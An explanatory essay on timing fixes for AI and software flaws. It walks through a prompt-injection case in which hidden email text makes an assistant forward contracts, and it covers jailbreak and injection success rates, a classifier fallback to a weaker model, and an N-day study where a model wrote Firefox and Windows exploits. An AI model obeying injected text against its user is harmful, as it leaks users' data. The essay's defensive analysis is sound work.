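# Fixing critical AI vulnerabilities: immediately or on a schedule

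## Flaws in AI systems and what counts as fixing one

An AI system, such as a chatbot or an assistant that reads its user's email and acts on it, can have weaknesses that let someone make it do what its developer or user meant to prevent. Security engineers call such a weakness a vulnerability, or a flaw. An exploit is a working method or program that uses the flaw to cause harm. A developer who learns of a serious flaw can release a fix as soon as one exists or hold it for the next scheduled release. Software companies have faced this choice for decades. The choice is harder to state for AI, mostly because it is much less clear what "fixed" means for the behaviour of a trained model than for a piece of code.

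A hypothetical email assistant can read the user's inbox, search their documents and send mail. It runs on a large language model, an AI that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. An attacker sends the user a message with hidden text telling the assistant to forward the latest contracts to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads that message too, and occasionally follows the hidden instruction. Developers worry about similar cases. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical email that gets a browser agent (an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions) to send off tax documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives almost the same example, and adds that the attacker can send the same email to a thousand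 inboxes without picking a victim.

### Where the flaw can lie

Some flaws lie in behaviour that the model learned in training. Nobody wrote that behaviour as code, so there is no faulty line to correct. Attackers exploit it in two main ways. The first is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, which the attacker uses in their own conversation with the model. Most jailbreaks unlock something narrow, but a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful outputs. The second is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent reads, such as an email, to turn the agent against its user. That user has usually only asked for a summary.

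Other flaws lie in the safeguards around the model. These safeguards include the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, the permissions that limit what an agent may do, and safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. The email assistant also has a safeguard flaw, because its permissions let it send documents to any address without asking. How serious a gap in a classifier is depends on what it lets through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak can get past the classifier without reaching anything dangerous.

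Safeguards can also introduce vulnerabilities. When a cybersecurity classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. In one test of prompt injection against coding agents, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response, and the attacks in those requests succeeded 9.77% of the time. No attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or in the 2,826 it answered in a harsher version of the test. The two groups of requests probably differed in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison of the models. Still, a developer who had seen only the overall failure rate might well have retrained Fable 5.1, which would have done very little to stop these attacks.

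The rest of the system is ordinary software: the app, the servers, the database and third-party code libraries. Suppose a bug in the email assistant's web server lets a stranger download attachments without logging in. The contracts still leak, but the model isn't involved, so the developer can treat the bug as any software company would.

### Repairs and rates

SQL injection is the textbook case of a code flaw with a definite repair. Many websites build database commands out of text that visitors type. If a visitor types a fragment of SQL, the language of those commands, the database may run it. The repair is the parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command, whatever it contains. This change removes the flaw at that point in the code, and the attack will fail there however many times someone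 tries it.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection's resemblance to SQL injection is dangerous. David C points out that a current language model receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and only predicts what comes next. Nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between instructions and content. Developers can train the model to favour their own instructions or put markers around outside content, and both help somewhat. But there are endless ways to rephrase an attack, and David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed the way SQL injection can be. OpenAI also considers it unlikely ever to be fully solved. Anthropic takes a similar view of jailbreaks and remarks that software flaws are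 generally easier both to find and to patch.

A fix to an AI system lowers the rate at which attacks succeed but doesn't remove the flaw entirely. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, or on about 3% of attempts. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. These rates are probably higher than real attackers would achieve, because the competitors could see the whole conversation and a real attacker usually can't.

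In the Fable 5.1 coding test, an automated attacker got 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. Anthropic then added a safeguard that inspects incoming content for injected instructions, and the share of successful tries fell from 9.26% to 2.05%. This was a large improvement, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 18 of the 40 scenarios, down from 31. If every try had carried the same independent 2.05% chance, the attacker would have succeeded in nearly all 40 (the chance of at least one success in 200 tries is 1 − 0.9795²⁰⁰, or about 98%). So the successes must have clustered, with some scenarios remaining quite easy to attack and others close to safe. The 2.05% average therefore understates the risk to users in the easier scenarios.

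The rate at which attacks succeed also depends on the attacker and the methods used. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, reported that attackers beat Claude Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within fifteen attempts. By September, the figures for the same model on the same benchmark were 0.4% and 4.8%. In between, the testers had enlarged the collection of attacks and begun to include answers from the older backup model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes often about prompt injection, pointed out that a run of 6,000 failed attempts doesn't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail, and he still advises against deploying any system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

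### Mitigation and remediation

In security engineering, mitigating a flaw makes it harder to exploit or less harmful without removing it, while remediating it removes the flaw or the system that contains it. People often use the two terms interchangeably, but FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, distinguishes between them. Under its *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), a fully mitigated flaw has negligible remaining risk but still exists until the provider remediates it.

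For the email assistant, a confirmation prompt such as "Send this to an outside address?" is a mitigation. It will stop many leaks, though some users will click yes without reading. Remediation is also possible, but it works by restricting the assistant's permissions and leaves the model as easy to trick as before. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes content from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. A stranger has no right to forward the user's contracts, so the assistant shouldn't be able to forward them while it is reading a stranger's email. If the developer enforces this in ordinary code, the hidden text can't get the contracts forwarded, however persuasive it is, but the assistant can also do less for the user.

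Retraining a model does not fit neatly under either "remediation" or "mitigation". FedRAMP (2026) defines a remediated vulnerability as one that someone has neutralised or eliminated and that "is no longer detected". That definition works for a missing line of code, but whether anyone detects a flaw that appears once in fifty tries depends on how many times they test for it. Strictly speaking, retraining is a mitigation, and often a very good one. Developers still call it a fix, meaning the lasting change they were working towards rather than the stopgap, which is reasonable as long as nobody takes it to mean that the flaw has been removed.

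### Five moments on the clock

Someone could start or stop timing a fix at any of five moments between the discovery of a flaw and the end of the danger. The assistant and the dates here are invented.

| Moment | What happens | Day |
|---|---|---|
| (Launch) | The assistant goes on sale with the flaw in it | 0 |
| Found | A researcher gets it to forward a document and tells the developer | 60 |
| Confirmed | The developer's team reproduces the attack, with 4 successes in 200 tries | 62 |
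| Mitigated | The web version starts asking users before it sends anything outside their company | 63 |
| Fixed | A new release takes away the power to send mail while the assistant reads outsiders' messages | 90 |
| In use everywhere | The last customer with the desktop version installs that release | 120 |

The developer can truthfully announce that it acted within a day of confirming the problem. The fix was ready 30 days after the report and reached every customer 60 days after the report. The exposure window, meaning the time from when a flaw can first be exploited until every affected user is protected, was 120 days. It began at launch, 60 days before the developer learned of the flaw, and a faster response could not have shortened those first 60 days.

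The confirmation step in this table is often a formality for a code flaw, but it takes some statistics for a behavioural flaw. If an attack works on one try in fifty and the tries are independent, a team that repeats it 20 times will see no successes about two times in three, and may close the report as a mistake. The team needs 149 tries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. After a fix, 149 straight failures likewise show only that the attack's success rate is probably below 2%. At exactly 2%, an email that reaches a thousand such assistants would still leak about twenty people's documents.

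The gap between the last two moments varies widely. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can switch everyone over almost at once. When OpenAI described its retrained browser agent in December 2025, all users of the product already had it. A fix that customers have to install themselves doesn't take effect until they do.

A promise to act "immediately" means little unless it is clear when the response period starts and what action ends it. Anthropic has promised that for the most severe class of jailbreaks it will "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity". This covers the time from confirmation to the start of mitigation, but not the time needed to confirm severity or produce a lasting fix. FedRAMP counts from the provider's evaluation of the flaw and sets deadlines that vary with severity. Providers can meet these deadlines with a partial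 mitigation that reduces the potential harm to a lower level. FedRAMP is stricter about flaws that attackers are known to have used already, which providers should remediate by a set date even if they have fully mitigated them. A provider could therefore satisfy one of these rules and still be weeks away from satisfying another.

### What a schedule is for

Fixing flaws "on a schedule" can mean several things. In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing most of its security fixes together on the second Tuesday of each month, now known as Patch Tuesday, with exceptions for emergencies. Many large organisations install such fixes on their own schedule, and only after a change-approval meeting where the people responsible for the affected systems review what will change, how it was tested and how to undo it. For AI models, the natural time for a scheduled fix is the next planned model release.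 Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so a behavioural flaw discovered just after the June launch and left for the next version would have stayed open for almost twelve weeks.

Organisations adopted schedules partly because fixes that arrive at random are disruptive. Each time, administrators have to drop other work, test the fix against their own software and restart machines that people are using. With a known date, they can have staff ready, test a bundle of fixes together and restart once. A schedule can also help security, because a published fix gives attackers a strong hint about where the flaw was, and defenders who know the date can be ready to install the fix on the day it appears.

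Retraining a model to fix one flaw can change its behaviour elsewhere, so a careful developer repeats a broad set of tests before releasing the new version. Anthropic's report on its tests of Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and covers areas from biological weapons to honesty. Much of this work takes the same effort whether the new version fixes one flaw or twenty, which gives developers a strong incentive to wait and fix several together. Changes outside the model are easier to make between releases. FedRAMP distinguishes routine recurring changes, which include regular work to mitigate and remediate flaws, from transformative changes, which need in-depth assessment. An adjusted permission would usually count as routine, but a retrained model is harder to classify.

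In practice developers often do both. Anthropic found weaknesses in Claude Mythos 5, including in some areas of child safety. It largely dealt with them by updating the standing instructions in its chat product, and left the work on the model's training to future releases. In June 2026 CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws rapidly and defer lower-risk ones. Six days later FedRAMP (2026) declared monthly vulnerability scans insufficient, though most cloud services certified under its older rules still relied on them. A monthly schedule is safe only if attackers usually need more than a month to exploit a flaw.

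## How quickly an open flaw becomes dangerous

A published fix contains hints about the flaw it repairs. To use them, a specialist used to have to compare the program before and after the update, and often needed days or weeks to turn the difference into a working exploit. The main argument for fixing flaws immediately is that much of this delay has gone.

The risk from a flaw builds up over the exposure window, and it builds much faster once an attacker has a working exploit. As Federal Times reported, the US research organisation RAND found in 2017 that a fully working exploit took a median of 22 days to write once someone had found the flaw. A company that installs every fix 30 days after publication is exposed to a working exploit for 8 days if attackers need 22 days to write one, and for 29 days if they need one day.

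### From patch to exploit

An N-day is a publicly disclosed flaw that some systems have not yet patched. (A zero-day is a flaw the software's maker does not yet know about.) The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its installation on a given system. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how far Anthropic's models could automate the exploitation of N-days.

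The first test used Mozilla's Firefox browser, partly because it is close to a best case for defenders. Firefox downloads updates in the background, and Mozilla can ship an urgent fix on its own and had recently moved small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. But Firefox's source code is public, and fixes appear there before users receive them. The median wait for the patches in the study was 19 days. Linux has a similar problem. When the researcher Hyunwoo Kim publicly posted a fix for a serious Linux flaw, he told only a closed group of security engineers why it mattered. Someone else noticed the change, worked out its significance and shared it publicly.

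Xiao and colleagues tested the model on 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs the code in web pages. The model worked on an isolated Linux machine with no internet access. For each flaw, it received the lines of code that the fix had changed, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It did not receive the written advisory, the original reporter's demonstration of the bug, or the maintainers' test for it, which the researchers had removed.

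The model was graded in two stages. It first had to write a program that crashed the old copy of the engine but not the new one, which showed that it had found the right bug. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that read a randomly generated secret from a file the engine could not normally access, again only on the old copy. Since the model could not guess the secret, reading it proved that the exploit had broken out of the engine's restrictions.

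Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, produced crashes for 14 of the 18 flaws. The first took about 12 minutes and 13 of them arrived within 40 minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 managed 11, and the older Opus 4.5 only 2. Mythos Preview was also more reliable: over 50 attempts at each flaw, it succeeded every time on seven of them, while Opus 4.8 was that consistent on only one. The difference was larger for exploits. Mythos Preview wrote eight in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour, and Opus 4.8 wrote two. An attacker who had started work when Mozilla put the first of these fixes in its public code would have had an exploit 18 days before the release of the repaired browser. (This is a comparison of timings after the fact. The researchers used only fixes that had been public for at least 90 days.)

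The second test was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code of Windows. Xiao and colleagues chose 21 flaws from early 2026 in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Each lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine gain more control over it. The model received what an attacker would have on the day of the patch: the old and new program files, Microsoft's public debugging information and advisory, and the output of standard tools that reconstruct readable code and list the functions that changed. It could also test its attempts on a virtual machine running the vulnerable version.

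A full exploit had to start from an ordinary account on a fresh virtual machine and end with SYSTEM privileges, which give complete control. An AI grader then reran the exploit and checked for cheating. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 18 of the 21 flaws within six hours, for about $2,200 in usage fees. It then wrote eight full exploits for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. None of the other models completed one, though Opus 4.8 came close in several trials. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those.

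Companies that use Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates fleets of computers, probably patch faster than most. Even so, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of enrolled devices, and Autopatch forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any of these devices received the patch.

These were laboratory results. Besides writing an exploit, a real attacker has to find vulnerable targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine by itself, so an attacker targeting the whole browser would normally need a second flaw to escape the protections around the engine. The Windows exploits are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine. Anthropic also switched off its public models' safeguards for the tests, so those models would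 have been less helpful to an ordinary customer.

On the other hand, the main tests allowed only three attempts per flaw, and a determined attacker could pay for more. The number of Firefox crashes also rose from 2 to 14 over a few generations of models. So the June figures probably already underestimate what attackers with the best models can do.

Xiao and colleagues give some older cases for comparison. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking products, took about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 N-days took a month or more to exploit. The Mandiant figure is the most useful of these. WannaCry's makers reused an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed before the patch existed, so the 59 days are very weak evidence of how long the exploit took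 to write.

### How long patches take to install

Defenders have not sped up to match. According to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), which covers Verizon's annual report on data breaches, the median time for full patching rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations fully patched only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue, the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. According to Verizon's own summary, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of the breaches, the first time this was more common than using stolen credentials.

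The patching data came partly from the security company Qualys. In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) counts a flaw as a separate case on each machine it affects. In 2025, 35% of cases were still open 28 days after the flaw entered the KEV catalogue, compared with 27% in 2024. About 9% seemed to have no prospect of being closed soon.

Abbasi also reports a median of nine days from detecting a case to closing it, far below Verizon's 43. This is probably because Abbasi's figure measures how long it takes to deal with one machine, while Verizon's measures how long an organisation takes to deal with all the affected machines. Because an attacker needs only one way in, the longer figure is usually the relevant one.

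The slowdown seems to come from the volume of work. The nine-day median held steady, but the number of cases grew by 78% in a year, from about 296 million to 527 million. Abbasi concludes that companies need automated patching. Abbasi's employer sells security software and would benefit from that conclusion, but the figures do suggest that telling overworked administrators to hurry won't achieve much. Releasing a fix early still gives attackers a hint about the flaw that same day, whether or not customers are ready to install it.

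Attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before its patch is released. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises a year of Mandiant's investigations, estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at −7 days, meaning that exploitation began on average a week before the patch came out. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

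A negative average is easy to overinterpret because it covers only flaws that attackers exploited, and a few zero-days used for months before a patch can lower the mean considerably. Patching is still useful when attacks begin before the patch. The three flaws that Mandiant saw attackers exploit most often in 2025 were all zero-days. One was in Microsoft's SharePoint Server, which at least two groups attacked before the patches and three more attacked afterwards. Installing the patches quickly would have kept out those three. Only the developer can shorten the period before a patch, and only once it knows about the flaw.

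It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. Verizon says that AI has helped attackers shrink the time available to defenders from months to hours, but its data are from 2025 and predate the latest models. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Most of the fall in Mandiant's average happened before any model could do what Mythos Preview did in the N-day study. The trend was already bad for defenders, and cheap exploit-writing will probably make it worse.

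Most flaws, however, never cause any known harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports a count by the security company VulnCheck for the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI tools, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. The 14 is probably an undercount, since some of the flaws were new and victims don't notice every attack. Exploitation of high-severity flaws is rising quickly. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted 146 newly disclosed high-severity flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 the year before. The case for fixing flaws quickly therefore depends on a small share of them, and Microsoft's ratings in the N-day study suggest that it is getting harder to tell in advance which ones those are.

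### What changes when the model is hosted

All of this evidence is about software that customers install, but many AI models run on the developer's servers, and people use them over the internet. This changes both how quickly attackers can exploit a flaw and how quickly the developer can fix it.

| | Installed software | Hosted AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a fix | Each customer has to install it | The developer can switch everyone over at once |
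| Learning from a fix | Attackers can compare the old and new versions | Attackers can see only that the model behaves differently |
| Looking for flaws | Attackers need a copy of the program | Attackers usually need only an account |
| Passing on an attack | Others may have to adapt the exploit to their targets | Others can paste the same text |

The N-day study applies only partly to a model whose weights never leave the developer's servers, because outsiders can't compare its old and new versions the way Mythos Preview compared two versions of a program. They can still rerun old attacks to see which ones have stopped working, which may help them look for variations. But those results are much less informative than a list of changed lines of code.

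For the same reason, there is little security argument for a fixed release day. Customers have no installation to prepare for, and once a fix is ready and tested, each day of waiting leaves every user exposed. There can still be good reasons to wait, such as testing a retrained model.

Not every AI product has this advantage. A desktop assistant or coding agent that runs on the user's computer has a patch gap like any other program, even if its model is hosted. Some developers let business customers keep their products predictable by staying on an older version of a model, but those customers also keep the old flaws until they upgrade. Downloadable models are even harder to fix, because the developer cannot recall copies that people already have.

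Attacking is easier in some ways. Anyone with an account can probe a hosted model without knowing how to program. Once someone has posted a working jailbreak on a forum, others can copy it without needing skill or $2,000, and it will often work straight away because everyone is using the same model. Prompt injection is a little harder because the attacker has to get the text in front of someone else's agent, which in the email assistant's case means sending an email.

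The developer of a hosted model has another advantage because attacks pass through its own servers. If it keeps records and its privacy rules allow it to search them, it can check whether anyone has already used the flaw. A company whose software runs on customers' machines often can't find this out for itself. Finding nothing is only mildly reassuring, because another attacker may have phrased the attack quite differently. But if the developer finds the attack in use, it knows it has no time left.

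These points follow from how hosted systems work, but no data like the Verizon and Mandiant figures backs them. A jailbreak seems urgent as soon as it is public. A flaw that only its finder and the developer know about is harder to judge. How long it can safely wait depends on how likely someone else is to find it.

### The chance that someone else finds it

For years, the best-known estimate of the chance that someone else would find and disclose a flaw was low. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) analyzed 207 exploits and the flaws behind them, which a private research group had collected between 2002 and 2016. RAND divided those years into equal intervals. At the end of each interval, it removed the flaws that others had found and disclosed in the meantime and carried the rest forward. The median share removed was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals.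 By this estimate, a developer who kept a flaw quiet for three months took a very small risk that someone else would publish it.

These numbers matter a great deal to governments that stockpile zero-days for spying. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely choose to tell the maker. But the 5.7% rediscovery rate is less reliable than it looks, because it depends heavily on the method of counting. In the same data, a quarter of the flaws had become public within about 18 months. Other estimates from that period, based on different collections of flaws, were as high as 15% or 20% a year.

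RAND could also compare its private collection only with publicly known flaws, so its figures would leave out any case where a criminal group or foreign intelligence service had found one of the same flaws and kept it secret. Those cases are the most worrying for a developer deciding whether to wait.

AI tools seem to have made rediscovery much more common. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a software developer who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel. The kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day by April 2026, most of them correct. Tarreau was also seeing two people report the same bug every day, found with slightly different tools, which was new. Even one duplicate a day would be at least a tenth of the reports, while RAND's figure for 90 days was under 1%. The two measurements differ, but these duplicates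 are arriving close together.

Other maintainers describe the same thing. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May of "enormous duplication" on the list. He attributed it to people using the same tools, according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. In one case, Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported the Linux flaw mentioned earlier nine hours after Kim had.

The Linux kernel's maintainers now require anyone who finds a bug with AI assistance to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, "often on the same day" (Linux kernel documentation, *Security bugs*). Finders should still keep the working demonstration to themselves. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, notes that the maintainers of several widely used internet name servers seem to have come to a similar view. This is a big change, since finders have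 commonly given makers 90 days to fix a flaw in private.

Duplicate reports show that the overlap exists but not how large it is, since nobody reports the bugs they failed to find. Controlled tests are more informative. *PROBE* (2026) compared the bugs that coding agents found with bugs that humans had found in the same software. For a typical type of bug, separate runs of an agent using the model GPT-5.6 Luna matched each other's findings about six times as well as they matched the human ones. The agreement extended to other models. Another model found a known bug 87% of the time when Luna had found it in all nine of its runs, but only 5% of the time when Luna had missed it in all nine.

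Weaker models can also catch up with stronger ones if they are allowed enough attempts. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether models below the frontier could find real vulnerabilities that an AI system had already discovered. Their combined runs found most of the vulnerabilities, though no single run did. Repeated scans found more, and spreading the same number of scans over several models found more still, because the models missed different vulnerabilities. An attacker without access to the best model can therefore make up some of the difference by paying for more runs.

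The evidence is mixed. *HoF-Bench* gave the models the files that contained the flaws, but finding the right file is a good part of the work in a large project. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models the same help with six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, and even then GPT-5.5 found only two, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws is a small sample and the models date from May or earlier, but the result suggests that when the strongest model finds a flaw through a large search, other people may not be able to find it for a while.

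The chance of rediscovery varies a lot from flaw to flaw, and the *PROBE* results suggest a cheap way to estimate it. The developer can run its own tools several more times. If they find the flaw on every run, the developer should assume that others have found it or soon will. If they find it once in nine runs, there is probably more time, though the runs don't show how soon a skilled human using a different approach might find it.

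All of these tests were on ordinary code, and it is uncertain how well the results apply to jailbreaks and prompt injection. Rediscovery is probably easier there, because a second attacker can use any wording that exploits the same weakness, and a very large number of people are trying to break popular models. Universal jailbreaks may be an exception, at least when they take an expert weeks to find. But if a developer's automated tools can find a jailbreak in an afternoon, someone else's tools could find it just as quickly.

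## Which findings get an immediate fix: severity ratings and deadlines

Security teams usually learn of flaws faster than they can fix them, and better tools for finding flaws make the backlog longer. If a team treats every finding as urgent, it works through them in more or less random order. Suppose it has 1,000 open findings and can fix 50 a week, and attackers will eventually use ten of them. If the team fixes findings in random order, those ten wait about ten weeks on average. If it first picks out 100 findings that include nine of the ten, it can fix those nine within two weeks. The tenth then waits about eleven weeks on average, only about a week longer than before.

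The hard part is picking the right 100. Software companies have traditionally relied on severity scores. Most publicly disclosed flaws have a CVE number, which is a serial number from a list run by the US non-profit MITRE. They also have a CVSS score from 0 to 10, which reflects how easy the flaw is to attack and how much damage an attack would do. This score is a rather poor guide to urgency because it normally leaves out whether anyone is attacking the flaw and whether attackers can reach the machine that has it.

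### Four questions and a deadline

In June 2026 CISA issued *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive for civilian federal agencies that bases deadlines on those missing facts. The previous directive gave agencies a flat 14 days to fix a recent flaw in the KEV catalogue and six months to fix an older one, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026). From 7 December 2026, agencies must answer four yes-or-no questions about each flaw on each affected machine, and the answers determine the deadline.

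The exact definitions are in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide from CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws. A machine is publicly exposed if strangers can reach it over the internet or another public network, wherever it is. A flaw is known to be exploited if it is in the KEV catalogue. It is automatable if attackers can reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to preparing, delivering and running the exploit. Its impact is total if a successful attacker controls the software completely or can read everything on the system, and otherwise partial.

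| In the KEV catalogue? | Publicly exposed? | Automatable? | Deadline if impact is partial | Deadline if impact is total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade |
| No | No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | No | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
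| Yes | Yes | No | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

A flaw that meets at least three of the four criteria must be fixed within three days, and any flaw in the KEV catalogue must be fixed within 14. Exposure is the only criterion that depends on the machine rather than the flaw, so two servers with the same flaw can have different deadlines.

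Where the table calls for a forensic check, the agency also has to look for signs that someone has already broken in. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, CISA's guidance for these cases is that the agency should work out within two hours of a KEV listing whether it has an emergency. It should then copy the machine's memory before installing the fix, because powering the machine down would erase that evidence, and finish a report within 72 hours. Taking a machine off the internet usually extends the agency's deadline, while a new KEV listing usually shortens it.

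CISA analysed one large agency and found that only 1% of its flaws had a three-day deadline, while 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. But Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them.

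Both could be right. CISA's 1% is a share of all the flaws open at one agency, including many minor ones, but new KEV listings often seem to have three-day deadlines. *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) lists four flaws that CISA added to the catalogue on Friday 20 November 2026, all due on Monday 23 November, so most of the time allowed was a weekend. One had a CVSS score of only 6.5, and many teams that sort by severity score would have left it for later.

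Getting the answers is also difficult in practice. CISA intends to publish them for each CVE number, except the answer about exposure. But Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, calculated that CISA's ratings covered only 45.8% of CVE numbers when the directive came out. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells such ratings and so benefits from pointing out the shortage. Still, an agency without a rating has to judge for itself whether attackers could automate an exploit, and the experiments with Mythos Preview suggest that such judgements go out of date quickly.

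The table sets the loosest deadlines for internal machines. If a flaw gives total control but attackers can't automate the attack and aren't known to be using it, an agency can leave the flaw unfixed on an internal machine until the next major upgrade or rebuild, which may be a long way off. Many of the Windows flaws that Mythos Preview exploited cheaply probably fit this description, since an attacker needs an account on the machine first.

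An attacker who gets into one exposed machine can then use flaws like these to get further into the network. *SSVC Just Got Teeth*, by the security company Securin, criticises the table for rating flaws one at a time when attackers combine them. Its example pairs a flaw in an exposed web server with one in the internal Windows login system. Neither is in the KEV catalogue and each could wait if rated alone, but together they let an outsider take over the whole network.

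### One flaw, several deadlines

Langflow is a tool for building AI agents. In June 2026 its developers disclosed a flaw that let anyone with an account run another user's agent by putting that agent's identifier in a request. This is an ordinary access-control bug in an AI product, so it has a CVE number and CISA's table applies to it.

The flaw's public record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026), appeared on 23 June with a CVSS score of 9.9. CISA judged that a demonstration of the attack existed, that attackers could not automate it, and that its impact was total. The new deadlines for ordinary flaws were not yet binding, but the table would have given an agency 14 days to fix a publicly exposed server and until the next major upgrade to fix an internal one.

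On 7 July CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue. The deadline for exposed servers became three days with a forensic check, and NVD's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, accordingly has a due date of 10 July. Internal servers went from the next upgrade to 14 days. The original 14 days for exposed servers, counted from 23 June, would also have run out on 7 July. So an agency that used all the time the table allowed would have been installing the fix on the day CISA confirmed the attacks, and it would have had good reason to check whether it was too late. (The public records also disagree about whether the repaired version is 1.9.1 or 1.9.2, which is an annoying thing not to know with three days to go.)

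The CVSS score, however, had fallen to 8.4 by August because the scorers now considered the attack harder to carry out, according to SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026). The new score may well describe the attack more accurately, but a team that prioritized fixes by CVSS score would have moved the flaw down its list after attackers had started using it.

A KEV listing is strong evidence of danger, but CISA adds a flaw only after someone has noticed an attack and CISA has confirmed it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, publishes an estimate for each CVE number and updates it daily. The estimates come from a statistical model trained on past attacks, which uses features such as the software's maker, the type of flaw and whether exploit code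 is public.

*CVE-2026-55255* (2026), a page by the security company SIRP, gave an estimate of 0.47% for the Langflow flaw around early July, when CISA was confirming real attacks. By late August the estimate had risen to 29%, higher than for 98% of all scored flaws. An older Langflow flaw, in the KEV catalogue since May 2025, scored 92.9% in June 2026, according to Thrunt's *Langflow Missing Authentication Vulnerability*.

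One miss doesn't discredit EPSS, because attackers would be expected to use about five of every 1,000 flaws with an estimate of 0.47% within the month, and this may have been one of the five. EPSS is useful for prioritizing a long backlog, especially when hundreds of flaws share the same 60-day deadline. It is much less useful for deciding that a particular new flaw can wait, since a new flaw has had little time to produce the signals the estimate depends on.

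### Stricter rules for cloud providers

CISA's directive applies to agencies, and to contractors only through their contracts. FedRAMP's rules for cloud companies that serve agencies also become mandatory on 7 December 2026. FedRAMP moved the date up from June 2027 because of the directive. Providers that aren't ready can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which they lose it.

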